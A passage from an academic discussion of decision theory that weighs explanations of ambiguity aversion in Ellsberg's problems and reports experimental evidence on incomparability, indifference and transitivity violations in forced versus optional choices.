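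Wariness explains the direct tests less well, because someone who suspects that the unknown urn is rigged should choose the known one and has no reason to let a coin toss decide between them.

Even if a habit does cause the choices in Ellsberg's problems, people might have good reasons for them. Siniscalchi's defence of ambiguity aversion, for example, does not depend on how people came to have it. But a common preference may still be irrational. Bewley, for example, keeps the independence axiom although he accepts that experiments contradict expected utility even when the odds are known.

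Experiments can still test factual claims that the arguments about rationality rely on. People treated the squares and the rectangles differently, which fits poorly with the sceptic's claim that incomparability is just indifference under another name. Nielsen and Rigotti's results also cast doubt on the claim that people who contradict themselves must be making mistakes. Violations of transitivity were far more common when people were forced to choose than when they could decline to rank the gambles, and indifference and incompleteness can explain about a third of the violations in the forced choices.
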